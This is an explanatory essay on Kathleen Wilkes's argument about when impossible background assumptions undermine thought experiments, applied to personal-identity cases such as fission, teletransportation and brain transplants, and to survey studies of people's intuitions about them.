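# Which background conditions of a hypothetical scenario must be physically possible for it to inform decisions?

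## Wilkes's argument about impossible assumptions

In a thought experiment, someone draws a conclusion from an imagined situation without carrying it out. Philosophers use thought experiments to examine ideas such as knowledge and duty, physicists have used them to find faults in theories, and planners do something similar when they work through a hypothetical flood. Many of these situations include something impossible, such as a frictionless surface, a traveller who keeps pace with light, or a person who divides in two. The Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes gave the best-known argument about when such an assumption undermines the conclusion, in the first chapter of *Real People: Personal Identity without Thought Experiments* (1988). Her view is roughly that it does so only when it is relevant to the thing being studied, and that the impossible assumptions in philosophers' stories about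 persons are relevant in this way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, last revised in 2023), someone conducting a thought experiment imagines a situation, lets it run or performs some operation on it, sees what happens, and draws a conclusion. In an early example, the Roman poet Lucretius tried to prove that space is infinite by imagining a spear thrown at its supposed edge. If the spear flies through, there was no edge. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it, and that thing also takes up space. The proof fails because a space can be finite and have no edge. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional space with a finite length and no end.

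Lucretius made a mistake about a background condition, which is anything we take for granted in a scenario while varying the factor under study. He assumed, without saying so, that whatever is finite has a boundary. Most background conditions go unstated, and this is usually harmless. For example, we assume that gravity works, that people remember yesterday and that courts enforce contracts.

Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, argues that thought experiments use the same ordinary reasoning as comparing a holiday in Bournemouth with one in Turkey. They differ from daydreams in their rigour. A daydreaming prime minister can simply decree longer university vacations, but a thought experimenter who does so must also accept shorter courses, longer degrees and a higher cost per student.

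### Kinds of possibility, and what a scenario is for

A scenario can be impossible in several senses. It is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself, as with a machine that is both running and not running at the same moment. A machine that runs for ever without fuel is logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction.

A scenario is physically possible if it is consistent with the actual laws of nature, and the fuel-free machine is not. The historian of science Edmund Whittaker, quoted in a Physics World article on the physics of impossibility, called the principles that rule such things out "postulates of impotence". According to each one, nobody can achieve a certain result, even if there are infinitely many ways of trying. Something can be very difficult and still be physically possible. A person travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would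 break no law of nature, but one travelling at exactly the speed of light would, because, as the physicist Matt Strassler explains, only something with zero rest mass moves through empty space at that speed.

Something physically possible is technically feasible if people can achieve it with the knowledge, resources and time available. A crewed flight to the Moon was physically possible in 1900 and became technically feasible in the 1960s. Accelerating the traveller to 99 per cent of light speed is still far from technically feasible.

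Wilkes's standard is theoretical possibility, meaning consistency with our current scientific theories. This matches physical possibility only to the extent that those theories are correct. In the 1890s, physicists knew of no energy source that could keep the Sun shining for more than a few tens of millions of years, so a Sun billions of years old was theoretically impossible. The Sun is in fact billions of years old, and physicists later discovered that nuclear reactions supply its energy.

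How much of this a scenario has to get right depends on its purpose. A decision-maker can use a scenario to test a concept or principle, illustrate a mechanism, or describe something that may happen.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine tests the principle that only pleasure matters. The machine would give a lifetime of pleasure to anyone who plugged in, and most people would refuse. Stuart (2020) suggests in *Thought Experiments* that they may refuse because they value connections to real events and real people as well as pleasure. Their refusal counts against the principle even if nobody can build the machine, and a government that meant to measure welfare by pleasure alone would have to consider it.

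Newton imagined a gun on a high mountain firing balls faster and faster, until the ground curves away beneath a ball as quickly as it falls and the ball circles the Earth. The same mechanism keeps the Moon in its orbit, and everyone who launches a satellite relies on it. The gun can be fictional as long as the scenario gets the law of gravity right.

A city council working out what to do if the river rises three metres has to assume a flood that could happen, pumps it owns, and roads that can carry the traffic. Technical infeasibility would ruin the council's plan, though it does no harm in Newton's cannon. Wilkes was writing about scenarios that test concepts, above all the concept of a person, so her argument has to be extended slightly before it applies to the council.

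### The standards of a real experiment

Wilkes describes a thought experiment as a visit to a possible world, the philosophers' term for a complete way things might have been. She defines this world as "like our own in all relevant respects" except that the imagined phenomenon occurs in it (quoted from her book in Beck's *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, 2014). We then try to work out what we would say if we lived there.

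Since the exercise stands in for a real experiment, Wilkes thinks that it should meet the same standards. Muñoz-Corcuera (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity*, sets them out. The experimenter needs a definite aim, must isolate the one factor whose role is in question, and must fix the background so that it stays stable and stays as it is in our own world. The reasons are familiar from any laboratory. If a team gives two new painkillers to the same patients at the same time and the pain goes away, nobody can tell which drug did it, to borrow an example from Meier (2022), in *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*

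The same reasoning applies to the old question of whether psychological continuity, the persistence of memories, beliefs and character over time, makes someone the same person through life. A well-designed scenario would break that continuity and leave everything else unchanged, including the body, the family and the law. If readers still judged the person to be the same, they would have evidence that psychological continuity plays no part in identity, and if they judged that the person had gone, they would have evidence that it does. But if the scenario also changed the body or the society without saying so, neither judgement would be much evidence either way.

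A thought experiment cannot match the real world in every respect, though. People mostly use thought experiments because a physical, technical, ethical or financial obstacle prevents them from doing the real experiment, and a ban on every impossible assumption would leave them with very few. So Wilkes considers whether the impossibility bears on the conclusion. The assumption that a human being travels at the speed of light can be acceptable in a study of particle physics, but it invalidates the result of a study of what human beings can survive, because it sets aside the facts about bodies that the study is about.

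Albert Einstein's version of this story, in which he wondered what he would see if he ran beside a beam of light, shows how to sort impossible assumptions. Cooper points out that a real runner would be too tired to notice anything long before reaching such speeds, and that the running shoes would burn up. None of this matters, because Einstein's conclusion was about light and didn't depend on the runner's stamina. The speed is also impossible for anything with mass, and the puzzle does depend on it. But Einstein was varying the speed to find out what would follow, whereas Wilkes's complaint is about impossibilities in the background, where nobody is examining them.

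### People who divide like amoebas

Her main example, which Bernard Williams and Derek Parfit both used, is people who split in two like amoebas. The case appeals to philosophers because one person cannot be identical to two. Suppose that Anna splits into Beth and Carol, each with all of Anna's memories and half of her original body. If Anna is the same person as both Beth and Carol, then Beth and Carol are the same person. But they are two people, so Anna cannot be both, and nothing favours one over the other. Yet it seems odd to say that Anna has died, since each of them has everything that would have counted as Anna's survival if the other had not existed. Parfit concluded that survival matters more than identity.

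Wilkes replies that the story leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge it. Readers don't know how often people split, whether they can prevent it, or whether they can always predict it or only sometimes, as with dying. They also don't know whether the society has marriage and how it would work, what happens to a university whose numbers double every few days, weeks or years, or whether pregnant women are barred from splitting. "The entire background here is incomprehensible," she writes. When philosophers ask what we would say if this happened, she asks who "we" now are.

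The questions matter because we often treat someone as the same person when dealing with debts, promises, marriages and punishments, and in all of these we assume that each person has at most one successor. Suppose Anna owes a thousand pounds. If splitting is a freak event, a court might make Beth and Carol share the debt and treat the matter as a puzzle. If everyone splits every spring, there will be a settled rule, and perhaps a settled view of which twin counts as the original. Readers who imagine a freak event are therefore judging a different case from readers who imagine an annual one.

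Wilkes argues that people who read the same story so often reach opposite verdicts because they fill the gaps in a thin description for themselves, as readers of novels do. Nobody can then tell whether a verdict comes from the change that the author described or from whatever the reader added. Many critics have treated the disagreement as reason enough to give up thought experiments about persons, whereas Wilkes treats it as a symptom of incomplete description.

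Wilkes's diagnosis, that gaps in the description cause the disagreement, is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. If it were right, fuller descriptions ought to reduce the disagreement. Meier, who shares much of Wilkes's scepticism, reports that philosophers keep devising improved versions of their cases and that these often only entrench the disagreement. Wilkes could answer that the improved versions still leave out what matters. It is at least as likely that some of the disputants hold different theories of what a person is and would disagree however much detail they had. Beck replies more directly that the story is a test of the concept we have now, and that a single, predictable split that changes no institution is enough for that purpose. He repeats this reply in *Reconsidering a transplant* (2016).

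Wilkes's second argument does not depend on social detail. Biological facts are so connected that nobody can remove one and keep the rest. Her example is that a full account of human perception must at some point link up with an account of language, because we typically see things under some description. The same applies to the body. An amoeba can divide because it is a single cell with no organs. Cooper works through what would have to happen for a person to divide. If people split down the middle, each half would have one leg and one hand and would fall over, and its organs would drop out unless skin suddenly grew across the wound. If they split into two complete people, they would first have to grow another head and another set of limbs. A woman of seventy kilograms would either become two women of thirty-five kilograms or have to gain another seventy beforehand.

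Each repair requires others, to the skeleton, the blood supply, the nerves and the way an embryo develops. By the end the storyteller has described some other species. Wilkes holds that "the sum of laws that group us together as human beings" rules out our splitting in two or fusing with someone else. She also warns that our ignorance of the brain is no evidence that such a thing could occur, even if, as philosophers sometimes point out, nobody understands the brain well enough to say that it never could. A conclusion that starts from "suppose this could happen" is open to the same doubt.

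### The dilemma

Wilkes draws these points together in a dilemma. A reader can imagine the person splitting either in the world as we know it or against a quite different background. In the first case, biology and physics rule out the event, so the story conflicts with its own setting. In the second, the event can happen, but the reader does not know what else has changed. Wilkes regards such stories as fantasy. She is happy to read them but thinks no philosophical conclusion follows from them, because in a world "indeterminately different" from ours, we do not know what we would want to say about anything.

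The important word is "indeterminately". A different world is no obstacle if we can work out how it differs, and sometimes we can. No known law of nature would permit the Moon to vanish tonight, yet anyone who knows some astronomy can say what would happen to the tides if it did. They would shrink to about a third of their present size, because only the Sun would still raise them. The imagined world is our own with one local exception, and we don't need to explain how the Moon vanished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection with an altered law of gravity. So, at least in some cases, we can avoid both horns of the dilemma when we know what the changed item contributes to everything else.

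The Encyclopedia agrees with Wilkes that thin description can be a problem, but treats it as a matter of quality. The more fully an author describes the relevant aspects of a scenario, the better the thought experiment. On this view, a badly described story about a person splitting discredits only that story, not the method. Wilkes thinks that scenarios of this kind about persons can never be described fully enough.

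### Natural kinds, and why persons are hard to isolate

Her reason concerns natural kinds, which are categories, such as water, gold or the electron, that figure in laws of nature. Ashtrays are not a natural kind. There are plenty of truths about ashtrays, but there is no science of them, and no law would settle whether a saucer full of cigarette ends is one.

With natural kinds, an experimenter can tell from the laws what is relevant. A physicist who imagines a heavier electron knows which equations contain the mass, and so which other quantities will change. The outcome follows more or less by deduction, and physicists seldom disagree about it. The experimenter can also check fairly easily whether an impossible assumption affects the outcome, by seeing whether it enters the calculation.

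For the concept "person", it is unclear which factors matter. They might include whether the whole body or only the brain stays the same, what the neighbours think, what the law allows, and whether the change was sudden. No scientific law connects these factors to personhood, so an author has no list of relevant factors to hold constant and cannot know when the description of a scenario is complete. Wilkes says of the question of relevance here that "it may not even have an answer in principle".

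Wilkes's argument uses two categories that readers can easily confuse. She treats "human being" as a natural kind whose laws rule out splitting. "Person", the concept the splitting story is supposed to test, is an everyday notion with too little science behind it, and its vague boundaries make the verdict unreliable. She also rejects any thought experiment that casts a non-human animal or a computer as a person.

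Cooper supports part of Wilkes's argument. Someone who applies a vague concept to an unfamiliar case has to make it more precise, usually by analogy, and which analogy comes to mind depends heavily on how the author presents the case. Applying an explicit law leaves less room for the presentation to influence the answer.

But a thought experiment can succeed even when it relies on a vague everyday concept. "Knowledge" is no more a natural kind than "person", and one of the most successful thought experiments in philosophy is about knowledge. In Edmund Gettier's 1963 story, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself gets the job, and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but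 it was not knowledge. Philosophers accepted this almost at once as a refutation of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Everything in Gettier's story is familiar. Thought experiments about people splitting probably fail because they combine a vague concept with a background nobody has experienced, so Wilkes's point about natural kinds is weak without her point about background.

Her remedy is to use "science fact rather than science fiction or fantasy". The later chapters of *Real People* discuss hypnosis, epileptic automatism, multiple personality and commissurotomy, an operation in which surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to control severe epilepsy. Under laboratory conditions, patients who have had this operation sometimes behave as if each half had a mind of its own. This is about as close as the real world comes to a divided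 person, and because the patients live in the actual world, investigators can look up further details about their circumstances. But real cases cannot be used to separate things that always occur together. The most distinctive claim of a theory that puts personal identity in the mind alone is about a mind that continues without its body, and no real patient is in that condition.

Muñoz-Corcuera reconstructs Wilkes's argument as follows. A thought experiment that does not fit the model of real scientific experiments yields no reliable conclusion. Far-fetched thought experiments about persons do not fit the model, so they yield no reliable conclusion and are on a level with literary fiction. He grants that the far-fetched cases do not fit the model, and thinks Wilkes defends this very well, but he doubts that they have to fit it. Since John Locke introduced such stories in the seventeenth century,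 philosophers have used them largely to bring out what people already believe, and it is not obvious that this needs laboratory controls. He also finds the comparison with fiction more rhetorical than argued, since many philosophers think that they learn from novels.

Philosophers remain divided over Wilkes's argument. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, defends a position close to hers, arguing that personhood is tied to constraining facts about the actual world. The recent paper *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that philosophers have relied less on such thought experiments over the last few decades, but finds no sign of bias in people's judgements about them that would justify the distrust.

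### Is floating iron a contradiction?

Wilkes sometimes makes the stronger claim that stories like the splitting person may be logically impossible as well as contrary to science. She compares them to an iron bar floating on water. An object floats on water only if its specific gravity, its density relative to that of water, is below 1, and the specific gravity of iron is between 7.3 and 7.8. A floating iron bar would therefore have a specific gravity both below 1 and not below 1, so she concludes that it is logically impossible, even though we can easily picture it.

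Wilkes is right that picturing something is a poor test of whether it is possible. We can picture some things that are impossible, and we cannot conceive of some that are real, such as what it is like for certain fish to sense gradients of water pressure.

The argument about iron does not work, however. These three statements cannot all be true: only things less dense than water float on it, iron is denser than water, and this iron bar is floating. So if the law of floating holds and iron has its usual density, the bar sinks. It does not follow that "this iron bar is floating" contradicts itself. For that, Wilkes would need the law and the density to be truths of logic, but people discovered both by observation. She has shown only that floating iron is physically impossible. If her reasoning were sound, every physical impossibility would become a logical one as soon as someone wrote down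 the law it breaks. The traveller at light speed, whom she is ready to allow in particle physics, would then be logically impossible too.

The law is not true as stated. A steel needle laid gently on still water stays on the surface because surface tension supports it, even though steel is nearly eight times as dense as water. The law holds for objects too large for surface tension to matter.

A defender of Wilkes might say that density is essential to iron, so a light metal that floated would have to be something else. Some philosophers, following Saul Kripke, do hold that natural kinds have essential properties which science discovers. But for an element, the property usually proposed is the number of protons in the nucleus, which is 26 for iron. Density varies with conditions. Iron boils at a little under 2,900 degrees Celsius, and its vapour is far less dense than water but still iron.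 Even if density were essential, the link between density and floating would still be a law of physics.

Wilkes's claim about human beings has the same structure. Muñoz-Corcuera, who accepts it, says that human beings necessarily have certain biological features, that the procedure in the story needs those features to be absent, and that the story therefore contradicts itself. The story does so only if those features are part of the definition of a human being. Some perhaps are, but it is hard to believe that the inability to divide is one of them, since a woman who somehow divided tomorrow would not contradict anyone's definition.

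Wilkes could drop the claim that it is logically impossible for people to split, and her argument would lose little. Her dilemma depends only on the weaker claim that people cannot split in the world as we know it, which the evidence from biology amply supports.

### Two rules with different verdicts

Wilkes's chapter contains two non-equivalent rules for thought experiments. Her strict rule is that a thought experiment must not contradict any current scientific theory. Her relevance rule is that it must avoid relevant impossibilities, meaning impossible conditions whose removal would change the conclusion. The table applies both rules to the cases so far and to an example from emergency planning.

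| Scenario and its purpose | Strict rule | Relevance rule |
|---|---|---|
| A human travels at light speed, to study light | Fails | Passes |
| A human travels at light speed, to study what a body can survive | Fails | Fails |
| A person splits in two, to show that nobody can be identical with two people | Fails | Passes |
| A person splits in two, to show that nothing important is lost | Fails | Doubtful |
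| Half a million people leave a city in twenty minutes, to show that a flood plan will save everyone | Passes | Fails, if nobody can move them that fast |

The strict rule is too severe in the first row, where it excludes a case that Wilkes wants to keep. It could also exclude the frictionless surfaces of elementary physics. She keeps these by treating perfect smoothness as the limiting case of a smoothness we can achieve, but this makes an exception for them because they are useful, and a storyteller could describe some of the fantasies about persons as extrapolations too. Oddly, the rule's results also change over time. A story about a Sun billions of years old would have broken the rule in the nineteenth century but satisfies it today.

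In the last row, the strict rule is too lenient. Emptying a city in twenty minutes violates no theory, but there are not enough roads and buses to do it. Wilkes was not writing about emergency planning, and a strict reader may object that a shortage of buses does not make the evacuation impossible. For the council, though, anything that nobody can do before the water arrives might as well be impossible. The relevance rule is meant to catch assumptions like this one, because the conclusion that everyone will survive depends entirely on the speed of the evacuation.

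The two rules may be reconcilable if we read the strict one as banning only assumptions that contradict theories relevant to the question. It is then the same as the relevance rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the broader reading as highly implausible, but its objection does not apply to the relevance rule.

The relevance rule is awkward for Wilkes because it does not rule out the case of the splitting person entirely. Part of Parfit's case is the logical point that one person cannot be identical with two, which holds in any world, however Anna's organs would divide. The other part is the value judgement that Anna loses nothing that matters when she becomes Beth and Carol. That judgement may well depend on what the reader assumes about her marriage, her work, her debts and how other people will treat Beth and Carol, so Wilkes's questions about the background fully apply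 to it. A reader who wants to use the story has to say which of these two conclusions they want it to support.

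## Brain transplants and teletransportation

Theories of what makes someone the same person through life mostly fall into two families. On psychological theories, a person continues as long as their memories, beliefs and character do. On biological theories, the best known of which is animalism, a person is a living organism and continues as long as the organism stays alive. Real cases rarely help us choose between them. As Meier points out, mind and body usually continue together, and in a persistent vegetative state the body continues alone, but there are no cases of a mind continuing without its body, so philosophers invent them. In John Locke's example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler, and Locke thought everyone would recognise the result as the prince. Modern versions involve a machine or a surgeon instead of a soul.

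### Parfit's teletransporter

The machine in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sends people to Mars. The traveller presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a replicator there builds an identical brain and body out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller pressed the button, somebody wakes up on Mars and remembers pressing it. A reader who thinks that the traveller has arrived, rather than died on Earth and been replaced by a copy, accepts that people can survive without their original body or brain.

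In Parfit's variation, the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but with a failing heart and only a few days to live. The traveller can talk to the Replica on Mars, who has another forty years ahead. They are clearly two people, since the Replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Parfit denies the natural conclusion that the traveller's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death, and holds that "being destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival". In both cases the Replica has the traveller's whole psychology, which Parfit thinks is what we have reason to care about.

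Parfit knew that many of his cases could not happen. Some, in a sentence that Wagner quotes, may be impossible "whatever progress may be made in science and technology". Parfit distinguished deep impossibility, which is roughly physical impossibility, from merely technical impossibility, which is due only to practical obstacles. He didn't think that either kind automatically disqualifies a case, because whether the impossibility matters depends on the question. Einstein's imagined ride beside a beam of light, for example, was useful even though it is deeply impossible. This view is very close to the relevance rule in Wilkes's book, which came out four years later, though Parfit and Wilkes disagreed about which cases pass.

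The teletransporter is probably only technically impossible, because Parfit's version records only the states of the cells, and memory and character probably don't depend on anything much finer. It would be physically impossible if it had to record the exact quantum state of every particle, since nobody can read an unknown quantum state completely and send it by radio.

### Schechtman's transplant

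Marya Schechtman's case, from *Staying Alive* (2014), starts much closer to ordinary medicine. An environmental toxin destroys people's livers, and doctors learn to clone replacements. When the toxin attacks other organs, they clone those too. Eventually it attacks every tissue except the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that supports memory and character. By then doctors can grow a whole adult body without a cerebrum, and they move the patient's cerebrum into it. The old body dies at once. Everyone calls this a full-body transplant and sees it as an extension of the liver transplant. Patients usually go back to their families and jobs.

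Schechtman's theory is that being the same person means continuing the same "person life", which has biological, psychological and social strands. According to Beck, her discussion implies that the biological or the psychological strand can be missing but not the social one, which requires other people to keep treating the patient as the person they knew. The transplant patient keeps the psychological and social strands and therefore survives. Schechtman does not present this as a proof. For her, the question is whether the case is "coherent and plausible", and she regards verdicts about survival as predictions, which may well be wrong, of how people would treat the patient.

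She adapted the case from one by the animalist Eric Olson, in which a surgeon offers to move a cancer patient's healthy cerebrum into the head of an accident victim. Most people feel that the patient would wake up in the new body. Olson admits to feeling this too, although his theory implies that the patient stays behind as a breathing body without a mind. If the feeling is good evidence, it counts against animalism.

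### What we say and what they would say

Beck thinks that what we say about such cases is good evidence, and that Wilkes and Schechtman discount it because of two mistakes. One is to confuse what we say about a case with what we would say if we lived in it. He uses the example of a society Sydney Shoemaker invented, where people change bodies as routinely as they have their teeth cleaned, and every custom presupposes that the person survives. Such details may help a reader picture the case, but they don't settle whether the person survives, because we can understand a society that applies the word "person" differently from us.

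We can even judge that the people in a scenario apply the concept of a person wrongly. In Beck's variation on Schechtman's story, surgeons move a woman's cerebrum into a new body and leave the old one alive but unconscious. Her society regards the old body as her and treats it like a patient with advanced dementia. The woman with her memories keeps coming to the hospital and begging people to take notice of her, until they get a restraining order. Beck says these people are obviously doing something monstrous. But on Schechtman's theory they have made no mistake, because the old body has kept the biological and social strands of the woman's life. Beck concludes that the theory does not describe our concept of a person.

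The other mistake, in Beck's view, is to expect a thought experiment to confirm a theory. A story that fits one theory usually fits several others, so it confirms very little. It is easier for a story to refute a theory. If a theory says that being the same person requires having the same body, one case in which we readily apply "same person" to someone with a different body counts against it. A few lines of description are enough, provided they do not hide a deep impossibility, and Beck thinks it is up to the critic to find one.

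Wagner objected to this in 2016. Some people who say they would quit their jobs if they won the lottery discover, when they win, that they don't want to. Similarly, we might find out what we really think about transplants only when surgeons perform one. Beck answers that we would then learn only what people think once their circumstances have changed. Which of them is right depends on what the verdict is used for. Someone analysing how we use the word "person" now can ignore such changes of mind, but a parliament drafting a law on transplant patients has to consider them, because the patients and their families will have to live with the law afterwards.

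Muñoz-Corcuera denies that Wilkes made either mistake. He argues that she wanted the background described so that readers could be sure only one factor had changed, and that she assumed throughout that they would apply their own concept. Using cases only to refute theories doesn't remove the need to fix the background. A case that removes only psychological continuity may refute psychological theories or confirm them, and nobody knows which when designing it. Unless the background is fixed, some unnoticed change might be making up for the missing continuity.

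His argument works for claims about how much a factor matters, but it is weaker against claims that a factor is strictly necessary, which are the kind Beck has in mind. If bodily continuity is necessary for survival, nothing can make up for its absence, so even a case in which something else does make up for it refutes the claim. Beck still needs some assurance that "same person" really applies in the case and that readers have not been guessing. This is harder to know when the case is described in very little detail.

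### How close a case must be

Muñoz-Corcuera would rather rank thought experiments by how much we can trust them than rule them out. He treats them as mental models. To find out whether four elephants would fit into a neighbour's living room, for example, we picture the empty room and then add the elephants. Thought experiments about persons rely on an analogy between the imagined situation and our own, and the stronger the analogy, the more we can trust the verdict. We could easily apply the concept of a person to a neighbour who lost his memory tomorrow, but we would have no basis for deciding whether it applies to a Martian that split like an amoeba, because we don't know whether the Martian has a mind or a society.

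Muñoz-Corcuera puts Schechtman's transplant near the top of the scale because her patients live among people with families, jobs and passports. He ranks her variation on it lower, since the old body is kept alive for no apparent reason, though everyone regards it as a discarded husk. In Beck's story, it is similarly unclear why a society would carry out a transplant and then shun the patient. Muñoz-Corcuera doubts that the society's members are persons at all if they act for no reason. This seems too harsh, given that hospitals today look after patients in vegetative states and real societies have shunned people for very bad reasons.

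The resemblance he requires is in whatever our use of the word "person" depends on, not in the science. He has no objection to magic in Locke's story of the prince and the cobbler, because how the prince's psychology reaches the new body does not seem to affect our use of the word. His grading is therefore a version of the relevance rule that allows for degrees. It improves on a flat yes or no, but anyone constructing a case still lacks a complete list of what to keep the same.

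Wagner is stricter. He accepts cases that respect the facts about actual persons, and calls such cases hypotheticals. In Thomas Reid's 1785 hypothetical, a boy is flogged for stealing an apple and grows up to be an officer who remembers the flogging. The officer becomes an old general who remembers being an officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory made someone the same person over time, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Reid produces this contradiction using only ordinary forgetting.

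Wagner rejects teletransportation, cerebrum transplants and other cases he calls counterfactuals as evidence about real people. He argues that our concept of a person developed among beings who never do these things, and that we would have a different concept if people regularly split or changed bodies. Judgments about people in such a world therefore do not apply to people in ours. He allows that these cases can show how rival theories differ.

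The concept of a mother raised a similar problem when fertility clinics began to implant donated eggs in the 1980s. Until then, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother. The old concept did not clearly determine which of the two women was the mother, so legislators and courts had to decide. Asking people in 1950 might have produced confident answers of little value, as Wagner would expect. But a legislature that had considered the question in advance would have been better prepared, even though egg donation was not yet feasible. So limiting scenarios to the facts of the actual world is too restrictive when planning for a technology that may arrive.

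Wagner's practical worry is about advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. Suppose we conclude from the transplant story that people go where their psychology goes. A patient with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, who has lost nearly all psychological continuity with the person who signed the directive, might then be someone else, and doctors might have no reason to follow it. Wagner thinks we should not settle this by imagining an impossible operation. The cases also differ, because in the transplant story another living person has the patient's memories and a better claim to be the patient, whereas in Alzheimer's disease there is no such person. We may judge that the patient has left the old body only because this other person exists, in which case that judgment has little bearing on the directive.

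### Bathroom scales and brainstems

Meier asks whether the cases meet three standards that scientists apply to real experiments: objectivity, reliability and validity. He illustrates the standards with bathroom scales. The scales are objective if the reading depends only on body mass and local gravity, not on room temperature. They are reliable if the reading stays the same as long as the person's mass does. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, which is weight. Meier holds that an experiment must be objective to be reliable and reliable to be valid. He exempts many other philosophical thought experiments, such as Gettier's story of the coins, because everything in their background is already well known.

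Meier argues that the teletransporter fails on objectivity, because it changes far more than the way people travel. If a machine can store a person as data, someone could delay the transmission for a hundred years and step out without having aged. Parents could skip decades and meet children older than themselves. It would be unclear what death is, or whether it requires deleting the last copy of the data. Any of these changes might influence a reader deciding whether the traveller survives. In a drug trial, scientists can deal with unwanted influences by using control groups and not telling patients which drug they received, but Meier sees no equivalent for a scenario this remote from reality.

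An author could remove most of these complications by stipulating that the machine works once, sends its message immediately and keeps no copy, and the basic question about the traveller would remain. The objection is stronger against Parfit's claim that replication is about as good as survival, because a reader's view of how good replication is could easily depend on what else the machine makes possible.

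Meier finds that individual philosophers usually stick to their verdicts but disagree with each other. Repeating a thought experiment with a different reader doesn't improve reliability, because readers supply some of the details themselves, as Wilkes also complained, and those details vary from reader to reader.

Meier's example of a failure of validity comes from Peter Unger. Surgeons divide a brain into smaller and smaller pieces and link them by radio, until every neuron sits in its own dish, miles from the others. We were supposed to learn about our own survival by considering whether the person still exists. Meier thinks we can learn at most about beings whose brain tissue, unlike ours, works in any number of pieces.

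Brain transplants do better on objectivity, because apart from the surgery, the world of the story is much like ours. Meier objects that the story assumes, without justification, that a brain would produce the same memories and character in another body. Brain and body constantly exchange electrical signals, hormones and other chemicals. Animalists and their opponents disagree about whether the person would survive the move, so assuming that the psychology would stay intact already favours one side. Meier does not call the assumption false, and he notes that recent findings suggest a transplanted brain could still support a mind. Wagner adds that the immune system may reject foreign brain tissue. Beck replies that Schechtman's patients receive cloned bodies, which avoids rejection and leaves only small differences between the old body and the new.

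The assumption that Meier does consider false is in another of Parfit's stories, in which Parfit's body and the brains of his two brothers are fatally injured, and surgeons put half of his brain into each brother. This requires them to divide the brainstem, which contains a network of cells that keeps us awake. Destroying this network causes an irreversible coma. Parfit conceded that surgeons would probably never manage to divide the lower brain without damaging its function, but he called this obstacle merely technical. Meier replies that the brainstem, unlike the cerebrum, does not come in two matching halves, and that its parts are so interconnected that no surgical instrument, however fine, could make two working brainstems out of one. If so, Parfit was wrong to call the obstacle merely technical, because the operation is physically impossible.

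Dividing the brainstem is not a relevant impossibility, because Parfit's conclusion does not depend on it. Suppose that the brothers have lost only their cerebrums and keep their own brainstems. Surgeons could then give each of them half of Parfit's cerebrum and leave his brainstem intact. The story would still end with two people who remember his life, and the puzzle about which of them is Parfit would be the same. The conclusion does require that half a cerebrum in a new body would carry his memories and character, because otherwise neither brother would have any claim to be him.

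An accurate physiological account may also change the verdict on a case that could happen. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, argues that brain and cerebrum transplants are theoretically possible, but that the person and the animal never separate when the transplants are described in a scientifically informed way. On this view, the animal that persists must be at least minimally sentient, and the transplant cases are no longer counterexamples to animalism.

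### Testing whether the judgements are stable

All sides have been relying on what readers would say about such cases, and in 1970 Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason for distrusting it. In his first case, A and B are about to swap all their psychological characteristics, and they know that someone will torture one of the two bodies afterwards. A seems to have good reason to want the torture to fall on the body that is now A's, because A's memories and character will by then be in the other. In the second case, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first remove your memories and character and give you false memories. You would probably still be afraid. Much the same thing happens to the tortured body in both cases, yet readers tend to think that its original owner has left it in the first case and is still there in the second.

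Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity* (2010), tested whether ordinary people respond in this way. Tierney, Howard and colleagues, in *How Many of Us are There?*, report that over 70 per cent of participants mentioned psychological factors when asked what a future person would need in order to be them. Over 80 per cent denied that someone with none of their memories could be them. But other participants were asked to imagine an operation that would permanently erase their thoughts, memories and personality, followed by painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain".

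Nichols and Bruno also repeated an earlier experiment about a brain transplant, asking people to rate their agreement that the person had survived on a scale from 0 to 9. The mean was 5.95 when the memories were preserved and 4.09 when they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but both means were within 1.5 points of the midpoint, 4.5, so on average people did not agree or disagree strongly. Williams had suspected that it matters whether a story is about "you" or about someone else, but Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern with both wordings.

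Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller, Caroline West and Wen Yu published a fuller test in 2024, in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*. They recruited 1,517 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. After they excluded 165 who did not answer the questions and 619 who failed a comprehension check, 733 remained. Each participant read one of eight versions of a story about having an operation. The operation either moved the participant's brain into a new body or wiped the brain to prevent an infection. It either succeeded or failed, and painful injections either followed or did not. If Williams was right, people should think that psychological continuity is necessary for personal identity in the transplant story but not in the brain-wiping story.

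In all eight versions, a majority said that they would survive or would feel the pain, including the versions in which neither their psychology nor their body continued. Only in the stories without injections did significantly fewer people think that they would survive a failed operation than a successful one. Latham and colleagues conclude that people do not contradict themselves across the cases. They may think that survival takes very little, perhaps only the persistence of a soul without any features.

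The effect of the injections is hard to interpret because participants who read about them were asked whether they would feel the pain, while the others were asked whether they would survive. The wording of the question could account for some of the difference. Meier's standard of objectivity is meant to detect this kind of problem.

A second round, which recruited 2,311 people and included 1,109 in the analysis, tested whether changes to the story would shift the majority. Some versions said that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before and after the operation. In others, the person who woke up had a separate name, or scientists with no interest in the patient's survival replaced the doctors. Most people still answered that they would survive. The separate name lowered the proportion in one version, the failed brain wipe with injections, but across all the versions with a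 name, 62.5 per cent of participants said they were the named person.

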